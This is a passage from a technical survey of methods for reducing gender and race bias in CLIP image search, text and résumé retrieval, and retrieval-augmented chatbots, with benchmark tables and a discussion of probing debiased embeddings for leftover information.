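Lazzaro and colleagues suggest labelling each query with the group of the person in its photograph. Recall@K can then be computed separately for photographs of women and of men, which shows whether a search engine is worse at finding one group. MaxSkew cannot show this, since a page of results can have the right mix of people and still show the wrong photographs. Lazzaro and colleagues also build one collection with equal groups and others with uneven groups, such as a 30 to 70 split. Skew in the results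 from the balanced collection must come from the model.

### Ways to change the embeddings

The simplest methods estimate the gender direction from prompts. Orth-Proj embeds phrases such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" and removes from each query its component in the space they span. Orth-Cali is a calibrated version. Both change only the text embeddings. Lian and colleagues object that this space also contains "doctor". If the two prompts are (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first number is the profession and the second is gender, they span the whole plane, so removing that space leaves nothing. Their difference, (0, 2), contains only gender, so removing only that direction is safer.

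A second family of methods edits individual numbers in the embedding. CLIP-clip finds the positions that carry the most information about gender in labelled images and deletes them from both image and text embeddings. SFID replaces such positions with their average over images whose gender a classifier predicts with low confidence. Both methods assume that gender information is concentrated in a few positions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested this assumption on CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers. Of the 100 positions most useful for predicting gender, 37 were also among the 100 most useful for predicting race, so editing them risks damaging other information. When they repeated the search on a second dataset, only 40 of the 100 gender positions were the same. After SFID had replaced 100 positions, a linear probe still identified gender 94.0% of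 the time, compared with 94.7% before.

Zhao and colleagues propose SPD, a method that removes directions instead. It finds them with INLP, the repeated training of linear classifiers described in the previous section, and then adds the same neutral average back to every embedding to keep the vectors in the model's usual range. Removing five directions lowered the probe's accuracy in predicting gender to 67.7%.

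Trained adapters add a small network or a few learned vectors to the frozen model. PromptArray puts learned vectors in front of the query and trains them against an adversary. FairerCLIP trains new versions of the embeddings to be statistically independent of the attribute. Many adapters are trained on datasets of cropped faces and work poorly on photographs of whole people. To avoid this, Pang and colleagues train a network on general web images to convert text embeddings into image embeddings. They feed it "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse", and the difference between the two outputs is a gender direction for images.

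Zhang and colleagues' joint removal method also uses a small network to estimate the biased part of an embedding and subtract it. One term in the training loss makes the part removed from a caption resemble the part removed from its image. Training also swaps the gendered word in half of the captions and requires the debiased caption to match the same images as the original did. If this worked perfectly, "a female doctor" and "a male doctor" would return the same pictures, so the method suits only neutral queries.

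### The closed-form compromise

All of these methods require a choice of how much to remove. Lian and colleagues set this amount with a formula that needs no training or labelled images. A language model first writes several male and female versions of the query, such as "a photo of a masculine doctor". The average embedding of each set represents a gender, and the difference between the two averages is the direction to reduce.

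Every embedding e has length 1. Let s be the size of its component along the gender direction and c = √(1 − s²) the size of the rest. The new embedding keeps both directions but shrinks the gender component from s to some smaller α, and lengthens the rest so that the total length is still 1. Two quantities then pull against each other:

- The remaining attribute component is α.
- The similarity loss is 1 minus the cosine between the old and new embeddings, which is V(α) = 1 − αs − c√(1 − α²).

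With α = s nothing changes and the loss is zero. With α = 0 the gender component is gone and the loss reaches its maximum, 1 − c. Every α in between is Pareto-optimal for these two quantities, since lowering one raises the other. To pick a single value without knowing the task, Lian and colleagues divide each quantity by its own maximum and minimise the larger of the two. As α grows, the first rises and the second falls, so the larger one is smallest where they meet:

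α / s = V(α) / (1 − c).

Solving this for α gives

α = [E − c√(E² − s²)] / (E² + c²), where E = s + (1 − c)/s.

For an embedding with a gender component of 0.30, the steps are:

1. c = √0.91 = 0.954, so full removal would cost 1 − c = 0.046.
2. E = 0.30 + 0.046/0.30 = 0.454.
3. α = (0.454 − 0.954 × 0.340) / (0.206 + 0.910) = 0.116.
4. The similarity loss is 0.046 × 0.116/0.30 = 0.018.

The method removes about 61% of the gender component and causes 39% of the loss that removing all of it would cause. These proportions hardly depend on the starting point. When s is small, the loss grows with the square of the amount removed. If a share x of the component stays, the loss is about (1 − x)² of its maximum, and setting x equal to (1 − x)² gives x = 0.38. Even at s = 0.60, the share that stays is only 40%. The method therefore removes roughly three fifths of the gender component from every embedding,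 whether that component reflects a stereotype or a fact. A classifier trained on the resulting embeddings could recover gender by giving the smaller component more weight.

The "utility guarantee" in the paper's title limits how far the similarity between an image and a caption can move. The limit is the sum of √(2V) for the image and √(2V) for the caption. If both start with a component of 0.30, the limit is 0.38, compared with 0.61 for full removal. Neighbouring search results usually differ in similarity by far less than either figure, so their order can change even when the guarantee holds. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the geometry of the embeddings and not Recall@K or F1.

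### Benchmark results

They compared the formula with seven search and classification methods and two training-free variants of these, all on the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. The first table gives results for image search with neutralised captions. All values are multiplied by 100, and MaxSkew is measured over the first 1,000 results. The groups are men and women on Flickr30K, and combinations of gender and skin tone on COCO.

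| Method | COCO Recall@5 | COCO MaxSkew | Flickr30K Recall@5 | Flickr30K MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 13.4 | 91.0 | 20.3 |
| Orth-Proj | 74.5 | 13.6 | 84.4 | 14.1 |
| Orth-Cali | 75.2 | 13.8 | 85.3 | 14.3 |
| CLIP-clip | 76.1 | 9.9 | 87.7 | 11.7 |
| FairerCLIP | 76.8 | 10.2 | 87.9 | 12.2 |
| PromptArray | 77.2 | 12.8 | 87.2 | 12.9 |
| SFID | 77.4 | 13.2 | 86.8 | 13.6 |
| Closed-form compromise | 81.1 | 10.1 | 90.4 | 11.8 |

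On COCO, the two text-only projections lowered recall by about nine points without improving fairness. SFID lowered recall by 6.4 points, and its improvement in MaxSkew was smaller than the reported margin of error. CLIP-clip was as fair as the closed-form compromise, but its recall was five points lower. The text-only projections did reduce skew on Flickr30K, so a method that works on one collection can fail on another.

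Changing both the text and the images helped, but less than the nurse example might suggest. On Flickr30K, the formula lowered MaxSkew from 20.3 to 13.3 when applied to text alone, to 13.4 when applied to images alone, and to 11.8 when applied to both.

The second table covers zero-shot classification. On CelebA, the task was to distinguish blond hair from other hair, for four groups defined by gender and age. On FACET, a dataset of people doing jobs and leisure activities, the task was to choose among 18 occupations. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The table gives equal opportunity gaps in percentage points, first the average over the classes and then the gap for the worst class.

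| Method | CelebA F1 | CelebA gap, average / worst | FACET F1 | FACET gap, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 25.1 / 45.0 | 70.8 | 8.9 / 49.8 |
| Orth-Proj | 49.3 | 26.0 / 42.1 | 68.6 | 9.0 / 50.2 |
| Orth-Cali | 50.1 | 26.1 / 42.4 | 69.3 | 9.2 / 50.4 |
| SFID | 52.8 | 23.9 / 41.6 | 69.2 | 9.3 / 49.8 |
| FairerCLIP | 53.1 | 24.0 / 41.4 | 69.8 | 9.2 / 50.1 |
| PRISM | 52.9 | 23.9 / 40.6 | 69.0 | 8.1 / 48.3 |
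| PRISM-mini | 50.4 | 24.2 / 40.8 | 69.2 | 8.6 / 49.2 |
| RoboShot | 52.3 | 23.3 / 40.0 | 69.3 | 8.5 / 47.3 |
| Closed-form compromise | 56.5 | 23.6 / 40.1 | 70.7 | 8.3 / 47.5 |

On FACET, the first four methods listed below the baseline lost between 1.0 and 2.2 points of F1 without narrowing either gap. RoboShot, which also works by projection, had slightly smaller worst-class gaps than the closed-form compromise on both datasets but was less accurate. More importantly, CLIP recognised the occupation with the largest gap almost 50 points more often in one gender than in the other, and no method brought that gap below 47 points. A developer aiming for equal opportunity would miss that target with every model in the table.

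The compromise raised F1 on CelebA by 2.5 points, perhaps because gender and age had been distorting the model's predictions of hair colour. With another version of CLIP, ResNet-50, F1 fell from 60.7 to 58.5, but the compromise still beat the other methods, which scored between 55.6 and 56.6. In the image generator test described earlier, where plain projection often produced the wrong gender, the compromise produced the correct one 74.6% of the time, less than a point below the original.

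### When authors test their own methods

In an earlier comparison using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, Zhang and colleagues fitted CLIP-clip and their own network on the faces in FairFace, and measured gender skew on both FairFace and FACET. ImageNet mostly tests classification of objects and animals.

| Method | MaxSkew, FairFace | MaxSkew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy | Flickr Recall@5, text to image | Flickr Recall@5, image to text |
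|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.3% | 85.5% | 96.4% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.478 | 68.0% | 83.0% | 95.4% |
| Orth-Cali | 0.161 | 0.460 | 65.1% | 86.1% | 94.3% |
| Joint removal | 0.080 | 0.446 | 68.1% | 84.3% | 96.6% |

Joint removal cut the skew on faces by almost two thirds but hardly changed it on photographs of whole people, which are closer to what a search engine handles. The text-only method lowered ImageNet accuracy by three points, even though gender is mostly irrelevant there, as one would expect if it damaged the match between text and images. It also slightly improved text-to-image search, so one-sided removal does not harm every task. Using the text-only method to remove age instead raised skew on FairFace from 0.657 to 0.777 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by two points.

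Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 Flickr30K photographs with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. SPD lowered skew from 0.172 to 0.070 and raised Recall@5 from 83.1% to 83.5%, while SFID lowered skew to 0.074 with a recall of 82.7%. The difference in skew between the two is far smaller than the reported standard deviations of about 0.06. Both scores are also about as low as this test allows. Zhao and colleagues measured skew as the largest deviation in either direction over the first 100 results, and a random ranking of 1,000 photographs, half of them of women, would score about 0.08. On FACET, SPD narrowed the demographic parity gap from 11.6 to 9.9 points and lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 51.3%.

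In each of these papers, the team's own method has the best overall balance. Each team also chose the datasets and ran the competing methods, and the results for those methods vary a good deal between papers. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on Flickr30K, SFID lowered Recall@5 by 3.6 points in Lian and colleagues' tests but by only 0.8 in Zhao and colleagues' tests. CLIP-clip lowered it by 3.2 and 0.7 points, respectively. The two teams used different selections of photographs, which may explain part of the difference. Lazzaro and colleagues, who did not develop any of these methods, tested versions of CLIP debiased by joint removal along with several other models. They found that unfair results persisted and came from both the models and the collections.

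A developer should therefore use published rankings to choose which methods to test, then repeat the test on the collection the search engine will use. Two or three methods are enough, with the unchanged model and a random ranking for comparison. The test should include explicit queries, which the benchmarks above do not cover in search.

### Re-ranking the results

Even a perfect eraser may not produce a balanced page. Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, give the following argument:

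1. Suppose the image embeddings are completely independent of gender.
2. For a fixed query, an image's score depends only on its embedding, so the score is independent of gender too.
3. The top results therefore have, on average, the same gender mix as the whole collection.

If 70% of the collection shows men, about 70% of the results will too. This is a failure only if the target is equal numbers. A developer who wants results in proportion to the collection already has them, and MaxSkew as defined above would be close to zero.

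Kong and colleagues tested the argument on Google's top 100 images for each of 45 occupations. They measured imbalance as the difference between the numbers of men and women in the results, divided by the number of results. The whole collection had an imbalance of about 0.4. After CLIP-clip, the scores no longer correlated with gender, but the results for most occupations still had an imbalance near 0.4.

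Their alternative leaves the embeddings unchanged and changes how the program picks images from the ranked list. It first predicts whether each image shows a man, a woman or no one whose gender is clear. At each step, it averages the scores of the top remaining image of a man and the top remaining image of a woman, compares that average with the score of the top unclear image, and adds whichever scores higher, the pair or the unclear image. Suppose the men score 0.31 and 0.30, the women 0.27 and 0.25, and one unclear image 0.28. The first pair averages 0.29, so the program adds it first. The second pair averages 0.275, so the program adds the unclear image next.

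| Method | Imbalance in the first 100 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 0.62 | 58.3% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.38 | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training | 0.23 | 44.0% |
| Re-ranking, gender predicted by a trained classifier | 0.14 | 50.3% |
| Re-ranking, gender predicted from prompts | 0.06 | 46.1% |
| Re-ranking, annotators' labels | 0.00 | 49.1% |

Re-ranking gave far more balanced results than changing the embeddings, with similar or better recall. Adversarial training went below 0.4, though with the lowest recall in the table, so the argument does not set a strict lower limit for real, imperfect erasers.

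Recall fell by nine points even with annotators' labels, and some of this loss is unavoidable. The correct answers for each occupation are the 100 images that Google returned for it. If 80 of them show men, a page of 50 men and 50 women can contain at most 50 + 20 = 70 correct images. On Flickr30K, where each caption has one correct photograph, the loss was larger when fewer results were returned. Recall@10 fell from 93.6% to 92.6%, but Recall@1 fell from 67.2% to 41.2%, probably because re-ranking for a single result means picking at random between the best image of a man and the best image of a woman. Re-ranking therefore suits a page of results but not a system that returns one answer.

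The method's results depend on how the labels are predicted. For skin tone, labels from a trained classifier reduced the imbalance from 0.50 to 0.10, while labels predicted from prompts reduced it only to 0.26 at best. Kong and colleagues also note that the collection must contain enough images of each group, and that their program cannot detect whether a query is neutral, so someone has to make sure that queries like "male doctor" bypass the re-ranking. The paired queries described earlier need no image labels but have the same problem with queries that specify a group.

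### Balancing the training data

The last option is to change the training data. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models on a billion image-text pairs each. Before training, an algorithm removed about 10% of the data so that men and women appeared equally often and gender was uncorrelated with occupation. In a stricter version, gender also had to be uncorrelated with items such as computers and briefcases, from which a model might infer occupation.

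The two kinds of bias measured responded differently to balancing. The first was a general preference for "man" over "woman" as a label for ImageNet pictures, most of which give no evidence either way. Balancing reduced this preference, and the stricter version reduced it further. The preference depended mainly on the last data used in training, so balancing just the final 10% of training was effective. The second was the link between gender and occupations, measured as the difference in the probability of each occupation between photographs of men and of women. Balancing reduced this link too, but only in proportion to the time spent training on balanced data. This bias was worse under the stricter version than under simple balancing, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

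Brief fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore correct the general preference but not the occupational stereotypes, which are what most image search developers worry about.

Balancing the data tended to improve classification and worsen retrieval, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attribute to a change in the proportion of pictures and texts about people. But with a newer design, SigLIP, and a filter that discarded poorly matched pairs, balancing raised Recall@5 for finding captions on COCO from 86% to 87%, and ImageNet accuracy from 77% to 77.5%. They still conclude that balanced data alone does not make a model's behaviour fair in use. Kong and colleagues' argument also applies, since people will still use a model trained on balanced data to search whatever collection they have.

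## Measuring the effect on text search, hiring and retrieval for chatbots

Text search by embeddings works like the image search in the previous section, except that the engine compares the query with documents. Neither has a classifier to retrain, so any change to the embeddings can change the ranking.

Researchers test these rankings for bias in two ways. They can change only a name, pronoun or gendered job title and check whether the ranking changes, which isolates the effect of the attribute. Or they can run neutral queries and count how often the top documents mention each group. This shows what users see, but it mixes the search engine's bias with bias in the document collection.

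Swapping gendered words can still give misleading results. Chen and colleagues compared male, female and neutral versions of the same documents using 118 gender-neutral queries, such as "when is a partner too tall?". A neutral document that says "partner" shares a word with that query that a gendered version lacks, so part of the difference in their scores comes from ordinary word matching.

### Measures for text rankings

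Measuring gender bias in search results requires a rule for deciding which gender each document mentions. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) uses two lists of three words. In the simpler version, a document scores +1 if it contains "she", "woman" or "her", −1 if it contains "he", "man" or "him", and 0 if it contains words from both lists or neither. Rank bias (RaB) is the average score of the first t results. Average rank bias (ARaB) averages RaB over the first result, the first two, and so on up to the first t, which gives early results more weight.

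If the first four results score −1, +1, 0 and −1, RaB is −0.25 and ARaB is (−1 + 0 + 0 − 0.25)/4 = −0.31. Both measures are crude because a page about Marie Curie that never uses a pronoun counts as neutral, and opposite biases on different queries cancel out.

Swap tests compare the ranks of two versions of the same document. For example, a recruiter's search engine might rank a feminine and a masculine version of each of four candidates' profiles against the same competing profiles.

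| Candidate | Rank, feminine version | Rank, masculine version | Places gained by the feminine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| C | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| D | 240 | 200 | −40 |

Three measures describe different aspects of this table:

- **Top-10 overlap (IoU@10)** is the number of candidates with both versions in the top ten, divided by the number with at least one. Here it is 2/3 = 0.67, because B makes the list only as a man.
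- **Mean rank shift** is the average number of places moved in either direction, here 46/4 = 11.5. Almost all of it comes from D, whom no recruiter would reach in either version.
- **Directional rank shift**, measured by the rank-biserial correlation (RBC), shows which version tends to win. It orders the shifts by size and gives the smallest 1 point and the largest 4. The feminine versions get 2 points and the masculine ones 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, so the RBC is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.60. A value of −1 means that every shift favours the masculine version.

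The RBC excludes candidates who do not move and gives little information about how far the others move, so it means little without the other two measures.

### A hiring benchmark

These three measures come from a benchmark by Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) at Malt, a French marketplace for freelancers, in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. The team extracted occupations and skills from 660,000 real profiles, then had language models write 4,019 artificial profiles, 200 project briefs and 200 short queries in five languages. Another model scored how well every profile fitted every brief and query. On a sample of 80 pairs, its scores agreed with three human annotators' scores at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

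For 669 profiles, a language model also wrote a twin version that differed only in pronouns, grammatical endings and gendered job titles. The table shows how 11 embedding models ranked profiles for the project briefs. The last two columns give results for French, Spanish and German, in that order.

| Model | Parameters, millions | nDCG@10 | Top-10 overlap | Direction (RBC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
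| Arctic Embed v2 large | 568 | 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.53 / 0.73 | −0.04 / 0.12 / −0.10 |
| Qwen3 | 596 | 0.65 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.72 | −0.22 / −0.21 / −0.46 |
| PPLX Embed | 596 | 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.46 / 0.73 | −0.24 / −0.11 / −0.03 |
| Arctic Embed large | 335 | 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.03 / 0.40 / 0.03 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 475 | 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.44 / 0.74 | −0.82 / −0.78 / −0.70 |
| Arctic Embed medium | 109 | 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.73 / 0.84 | −0.03 / 0.25 / 0.26 |
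| Arctic Embed small | 33 | 0.54 | 0.75 / 1.00 / 0.79 | −0.15 / 0.02 / −0.21 |
| BGE-m3 | 568 | 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.64 / 0.61 | −0.36 / −0.29 / −0.53 |
| E5 large | 560 | 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.41 / 0.50 | −0.96 / −0.90 / −0.87 |
| E5 base | 278 | 0.47 | 0.20 / 0.41 / 0.25 | −0.99 / −0.98 / −0.97 |
| E5 small | 118 | 0.46 | 0.00 / 0.33 / 0.00 | −0.93 / −0.97 / −0.97 |

Larger models were not consistently fairer. E5 large and Qwen3 are almost the same size, but their top-10 overlaps in French were 0.14 and 0.83. Accuracy did not reliably predict fairness either. The three E5 models were inaccurate and heavily biased towards masculine profiles, but among the other eight, nDCG and overlap had no clear relationship.

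Jouanneau and colleagues cite Arctic Embed v2 large as evidence that accuracy and fairness can go together, because it had the highest nDCG and hardly favoured either gender overall. But its rankings were unstable. In Spanish, its overlap of 0.53 means that when at least one twin reached the top ten, the other missed it 47% of the time. Qwen3 was more stable in French and Spanish, but less accurate and somewhat biased towards men.

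In English and Dutch, every model had an overlap of 1.00 and an average shift of less than one place. This is weak evidence about fairness in those languages, because the English twins differ by only a few pronouns and Dutch marks gender so little that the twins are probably almost identical. Arctic Embed small's perfect overlap in Spanish may also reflect only that the model, trained mainly on English, is barely sensitive to Spanish endings. The direction of a shift needs to be read alongside its size. In English, Qwen3 had an RBC of 0.98 but an average shift of less than half a place.

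The benchmark covers mostly technical office jobs, and its twins do not vary names or career gaps.

### Names, dialect and political lean

Earlier audits of résumé search varied names instead. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan put names associated with different races and genders on English résumés and found significant disparities in the rankings. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) extended this design with 100 first names for each of four groups (Black and White women and men), all with the surname Williams. It also made edits unrelated to demographics, such as swapping random characters or replacing line breaks with spaces. If replacing line breaks moves a résumé as far as changing the name does, the model is unstable in general, and the shift caused by the name is weak evidence of bias. The same control would help interpret the results for the French twins, whose texts differ in many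 word endings.

Old audits may also no longer apply. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 chat models, not embedding models, on paired résumés and found that the direction of bias had reversed between model generations. Newer models favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

Bias can also come from the query. Tang and colleagues tested five embedding models and BM25, a standard method that matches words without embeddings. They used the health questions in African American Language described earlier and 3,723 pairs of left- and right-leaning queries about the same news stories. For example, one query about a higher minimum wage is about whether it would reduce poverty, and another is about job losses.

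Every system returned more articles that matched the query's political lean. The gap between left and right queries was 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article in the top ten with a right-leaning one counts as 0.2, so the gap is equivalent to one such replacement in every four to nine searches. Part of the gap may be legitimate, since a search about job losses should return articles about job losses.

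The gap in the health results is harder to defend because the correct answer was the same for both dialects. The score for each question was 1 divided by the rank of the doctor's original answer among 112,165 answers, so dropping from first to second place lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. Rewriting questions in African American Language lowered the average score by 0.023 to 0.051, though errors in the artificial rewrites probably inflate this figure. The gap was larger among real questions, at 0.034 to 0.091, but those questions also differed in subject. Translating the questions back into mainstream English did not close the gap and helped only the weaker systems. BM25 also had a gap, so embeddings are not the only cause.

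### Search quality after debiasing

The hiring benchmark and the study by Tang and colleagues measure bias in existing models, so neither shows how much debiasing reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues changed a search model by adding a gender direction to its internal vectors. Adding it at the input brought the scores of male and female documents closer together, but the main experiments did not measure whether the search results became worse.

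Afzali and colleagues measured both search quality and gender bias. Their ranking model represents each word as a weighted sum of several vectors, called senses. They found the two senses that best separated pairs such as "he" and "she" and halved their weight. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web queries and passages, nDCG@10 fell from 0.402 to 0.395. RaB for the first ten results fell from 0.047 to 0.039, a reduction of about one sixth. Both changes were small. They filtered out queries with explicit gender terms before measuring bias and did not report search quality separately for those queries.

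*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on LEACE, the linear eraser described earlier. Erasing confounders, properties that make documents look alike for irrelevant reasons, from text embeddings did not lower the average nDCG@10 on legal or news searches, and one legal task improved from 0.197 to 0.218. These confounders did not include gender or race. Chen and colleagues' finding of shared attention heads suggests that gender may be more closely tied to relevance.

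In hiring, debiasing can improve results when the training labels are biased. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 artificial CVs, each with two suitability scores, one fair and one biased against women. They trained neural networks on the biased scores, using embeddings of each applicant's biography, then counted how many of the 100 best applicants by the fair scores were in each network's top 100. The table gives averages over nine embedding models.

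| Training | Best men found | Best women found | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 93% | 40% | 67% |
| Original biographies, with an adversary | 91% | 61% | 76% |
| Gendered words deleted | 82% | 66% | 74% |
| Gendered words deleted, with an adversary | 88% | 69% | 78% |

The adversary, used as in the census experiment, helped more women than it harmed men. Deleting gendered words narrowed the gap further but harmed men more. This is a favourable test for debiasing, since someone had deliberately added the bias to the scores and a fair ranking was available for comparison. The networks left the embeddings unchanged and learned a less gendered representation on top of them. A search engine that compares raw embeddings cannot do this.

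### From the embedder to the chatbot's answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds text search to a chatbot. An embedding model, or embedder, finds documents for a question, and a language model reads them and writes the answer. The document collection, the embedder and the language model can each favour one group.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, asked questions with many correct answers, such as who is a famous athlete known for breaking records. They scored each answer +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B averaged −0.52, or about three men for every woman. The top documents retrieved by the embedder GTE-base averaged −0.25. When Llama answered using those documents, its average was −0.62, more biased than either alone.

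To study the connection, the team fine-tuned GTE-base to prefer documents about women, to varying degrees, and connected 20 of the resulting embedders to six language models. The results followed a straight line:

answer bias = s × embedder bias + language model bias + ε

Here s is the language model's sensitivity to the documents, and ε covers other influences, such as the documents' relevance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the line reached zero bias in the answers when the embedder's bias was +0.38. A line through that point and the original result has a slope of about 1 and gives an answer bias of roughly −0.37 for a neutral embedder. Balanced answers therefore required an embedder biased towards women, which would be unfair in an ordinary search engine.

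The approach works only if the language model's answers depend on the documents it is given. On political questions, the models' answers depended less on these documents, and no embedder could balance the answers of one model, Qwen 2 7B.

Kim and colleagues then measured nDCG@1 on seven standard search tasks, using the embedders that would balance each language model's answers.

| Embedder | For gender balance | For political balance |
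|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.519–0.528 | 0.481–0.526 |
| Projection | 0.380–0.419 | 0.369–0.506 |

Fine-tuning for gender balance barely lowered search scores, while fine-tuning for political balance lowered them by up to 0.045. The search tasks cover subjects such as COVID-19 and finance, so they would hardly show whether searches that depend on gender, such as one for male singers, got worse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to choose the best embedder before deployment.

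The projection method multiplied the gender component of every query, including those about viruses, to push the query towards the word "female". Erasure removes that component instead, so the large losses from projection are not evidence against it. No study described in this section erases gender or race from finished text embeddings and then measures ordinary search quality, so a developer has to run that test on their own collection.

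Most chatbots read several documents at once. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, modelled the answer's bias as a weighted sum of the biases at each position in the list of retrieved documents. The model predicted the bias of new combinations in 17 of 24 settings. They control the mix of documents by reranking, which leaves the embedder unchanged. They also warn that a chatbot can get a bias score of zero by refusing every question, so bias scores should be reported with the answer rate.

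### Fairness by topic and the 0.5-point rule

A single average can hide biases that differ by subject. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked a chatbot questions with two candidate answers, a man and a woman. Both were correct, so the right reply was "Both". They defined disparity as the percentage of replies that named only the man minus the percentage that named only the woman. The chatbot favoured men on questions about actors and filmmakers, and women on questions about human rights. Across five such topics, the average disparity was −0.04 percentage points, but the average ignoring direction was 1.75 points.

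Their system first retrieves 30 documents by embedding. A reranker, a model that reads the question and a document together, then picks five for the chatbot. Park and colleagues trained a separate reranker for each of nine topics:

1. They measured which gender the chatbot favoured on the topic.
2. They gave the chatbot one document at a time, sampled five replies and counted how often it named each candidate.
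3. They trained the reranker to prefer documents that led the chatbot to name the disfavoured candidate, with a penalty for moving far from its original scores.

They compared this with five alternatives on two question sets, RoMQA and TREC. The rerankers were trained only on RoMQA. Disparity is the average size over the nine topics, in percentage points.

| System | RoMQA disparity | RoMQA accuracy | TREC disparity | TREC accuracy |
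|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.69 | 55.1% | 1.56 | 89.9% |
| Reranker trained only for accuracy | 1.70 | 56.1% | 1.56 | 89.9% |
| Balanced numbers of documents about men and women | 1.93 | 55.4% | 1.12 | 92.1% |
| Debiased embedder | 1.62 | 54.3% | 1.43 | 89.9% |
| Chatbot adjusted to avoid biased wording | 1.74 | 54.9% | 1.66 | 89.4% |
| Separate reranker for each topic | 0.83 | 55.2% | 0.94 | 90.2% |

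The debiased embedder, fine-tuned as in Kim and colleagues' work, barely helped because it pushed every topic in the same direction. With a separate embedder for each topic, the RoMQA disparity fell to 1.18 points and accuracy was 54.8%. Park and colleagues give two reasons not to change the embedder. If it misses a document, no later step can recover it, and the same similarity score has to serve both relevance and fairness.

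They also found that fair search results do not guarantee fair answers. On eight of the nine RoMQA topics, the system was more likely to include the woman's article than the man's in the five documents, but on four topics the chatbot still favoured the man.

Every debiasing method has a strength setting, and a method can look fair simply because someone chose a setting that sacrifices accuracy. Park and colleagues therefore chose settings by a fixed rule:

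1. Measure the accuracy of the unchanged system on validation questions.
2. Measure accuracy and disparity for each setting on the same questions.
3. Discard every setting that loses more than 0.5 percentage points of accuracy.
4. Choose the remaining setting with the lowest disparity. If none remains, choose the most accurate one.
5. Test the chosen setting once, on new questions.

The rule does not guarantee a loss below 0.5 points in use. The debiased embedder lost 0.8 points on the RoMQA test questions, which can happen if accuracy differs on new questions or if every setting had already exceeded the limit. The rule is also unreliable when the validation set is small. Park and colleagues had more than 140,000 validation queries for RoMQA. With only 1,000 independent questions and an accuracy of 55%, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, three times the limit.

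The limit also depends on the quality of the labels. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used a similar rule but allowed up to 30% more prediction error on the original biographies. They measured that error against the biased scores, which a fairer model should disagree with. A limit as strict as 0.5 points makes sense only when the developer trusts the labels.

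## Checking what the debiased embedding still reveals

A debiased model may have kept its accuracy only because the eraser removed very little, so the developer has to test what the embedding still reveals. The easiest test is to train a linear probe on the same embeddings used to fit the eraser, but the result is almost no evidence of removal. LEACE, for example, guarantees that a linear probe trained and scored on those embeddings will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The probe gives everyone the same score, so every comparison between two people is a tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half.

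### Testing on new people

He and colleagues ran probes in three ways on the 85 CelebA combinations after LEACE. The ranges cover their four embedding models.

| Probe | Tested on | AUROC for the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The photographs used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear | Photographs of new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network | Photographs of new people | 0.863–0.903 |

Both results on new people reflect the limits of LEACE's guarantee, which covers only linear probes and only the data used to fit the eraser. The team fitted the eraser on photographs of one set of people, trained both probes on a second set, and tested them on a third. This imitates an attacker who knows the attribute for some of the people in a shared dataset and wants to infer it for the rest.

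A weak neural network can also miss information that remains in the embedding. Simai and colleagues used probes with five hidden layers and trained each attribute probe three times from different starting points, keeping the highest accuracy. They warn that the network common in earlier work, with a single hidden layer of 100 units, would underestimate leakage. They trained only one probe to measure task accuracy, so the comparison slightly understates how well the eraser works, which is the safer direction for an error.

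An attacker who knows a debiasing method's formula may be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues tested this on MiMiC, which shifts a language model's internal vectors from toxic to non-toxic by matching the averages and covariances of the two groups. New probes recognised toxic prompts 86.8% of the time from the original vectors and 71.3% of the time after MiMiC. Reversing MiMiC before probing raised accuracy to 84.9%. Nobody can reverse LEACE this way, because it maps different embeddings to the same output. A developer who uses a reversible method should also run the probes on the reversed embeddings.

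### Bias scores and biased decisions

Some developers skip probes and compute a bias score from the distances between embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) gave an early warning about this in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They found that two debiasing methods for word embeddings greatly reduced bias by the definition in use, but mostly hid it, because words with the same stereotype stayed close together. For example, after debiasing, "nurse" might be no closer to "she" than to "he", yet still have "receptionist" as a neighbour. A blog summary, also titled *lipstick on a pig*, reports that a classifier could tell which gender a word leaned towards with 98% accuracy before debiasing, and with 88% and 96% accuracy after the two methods.

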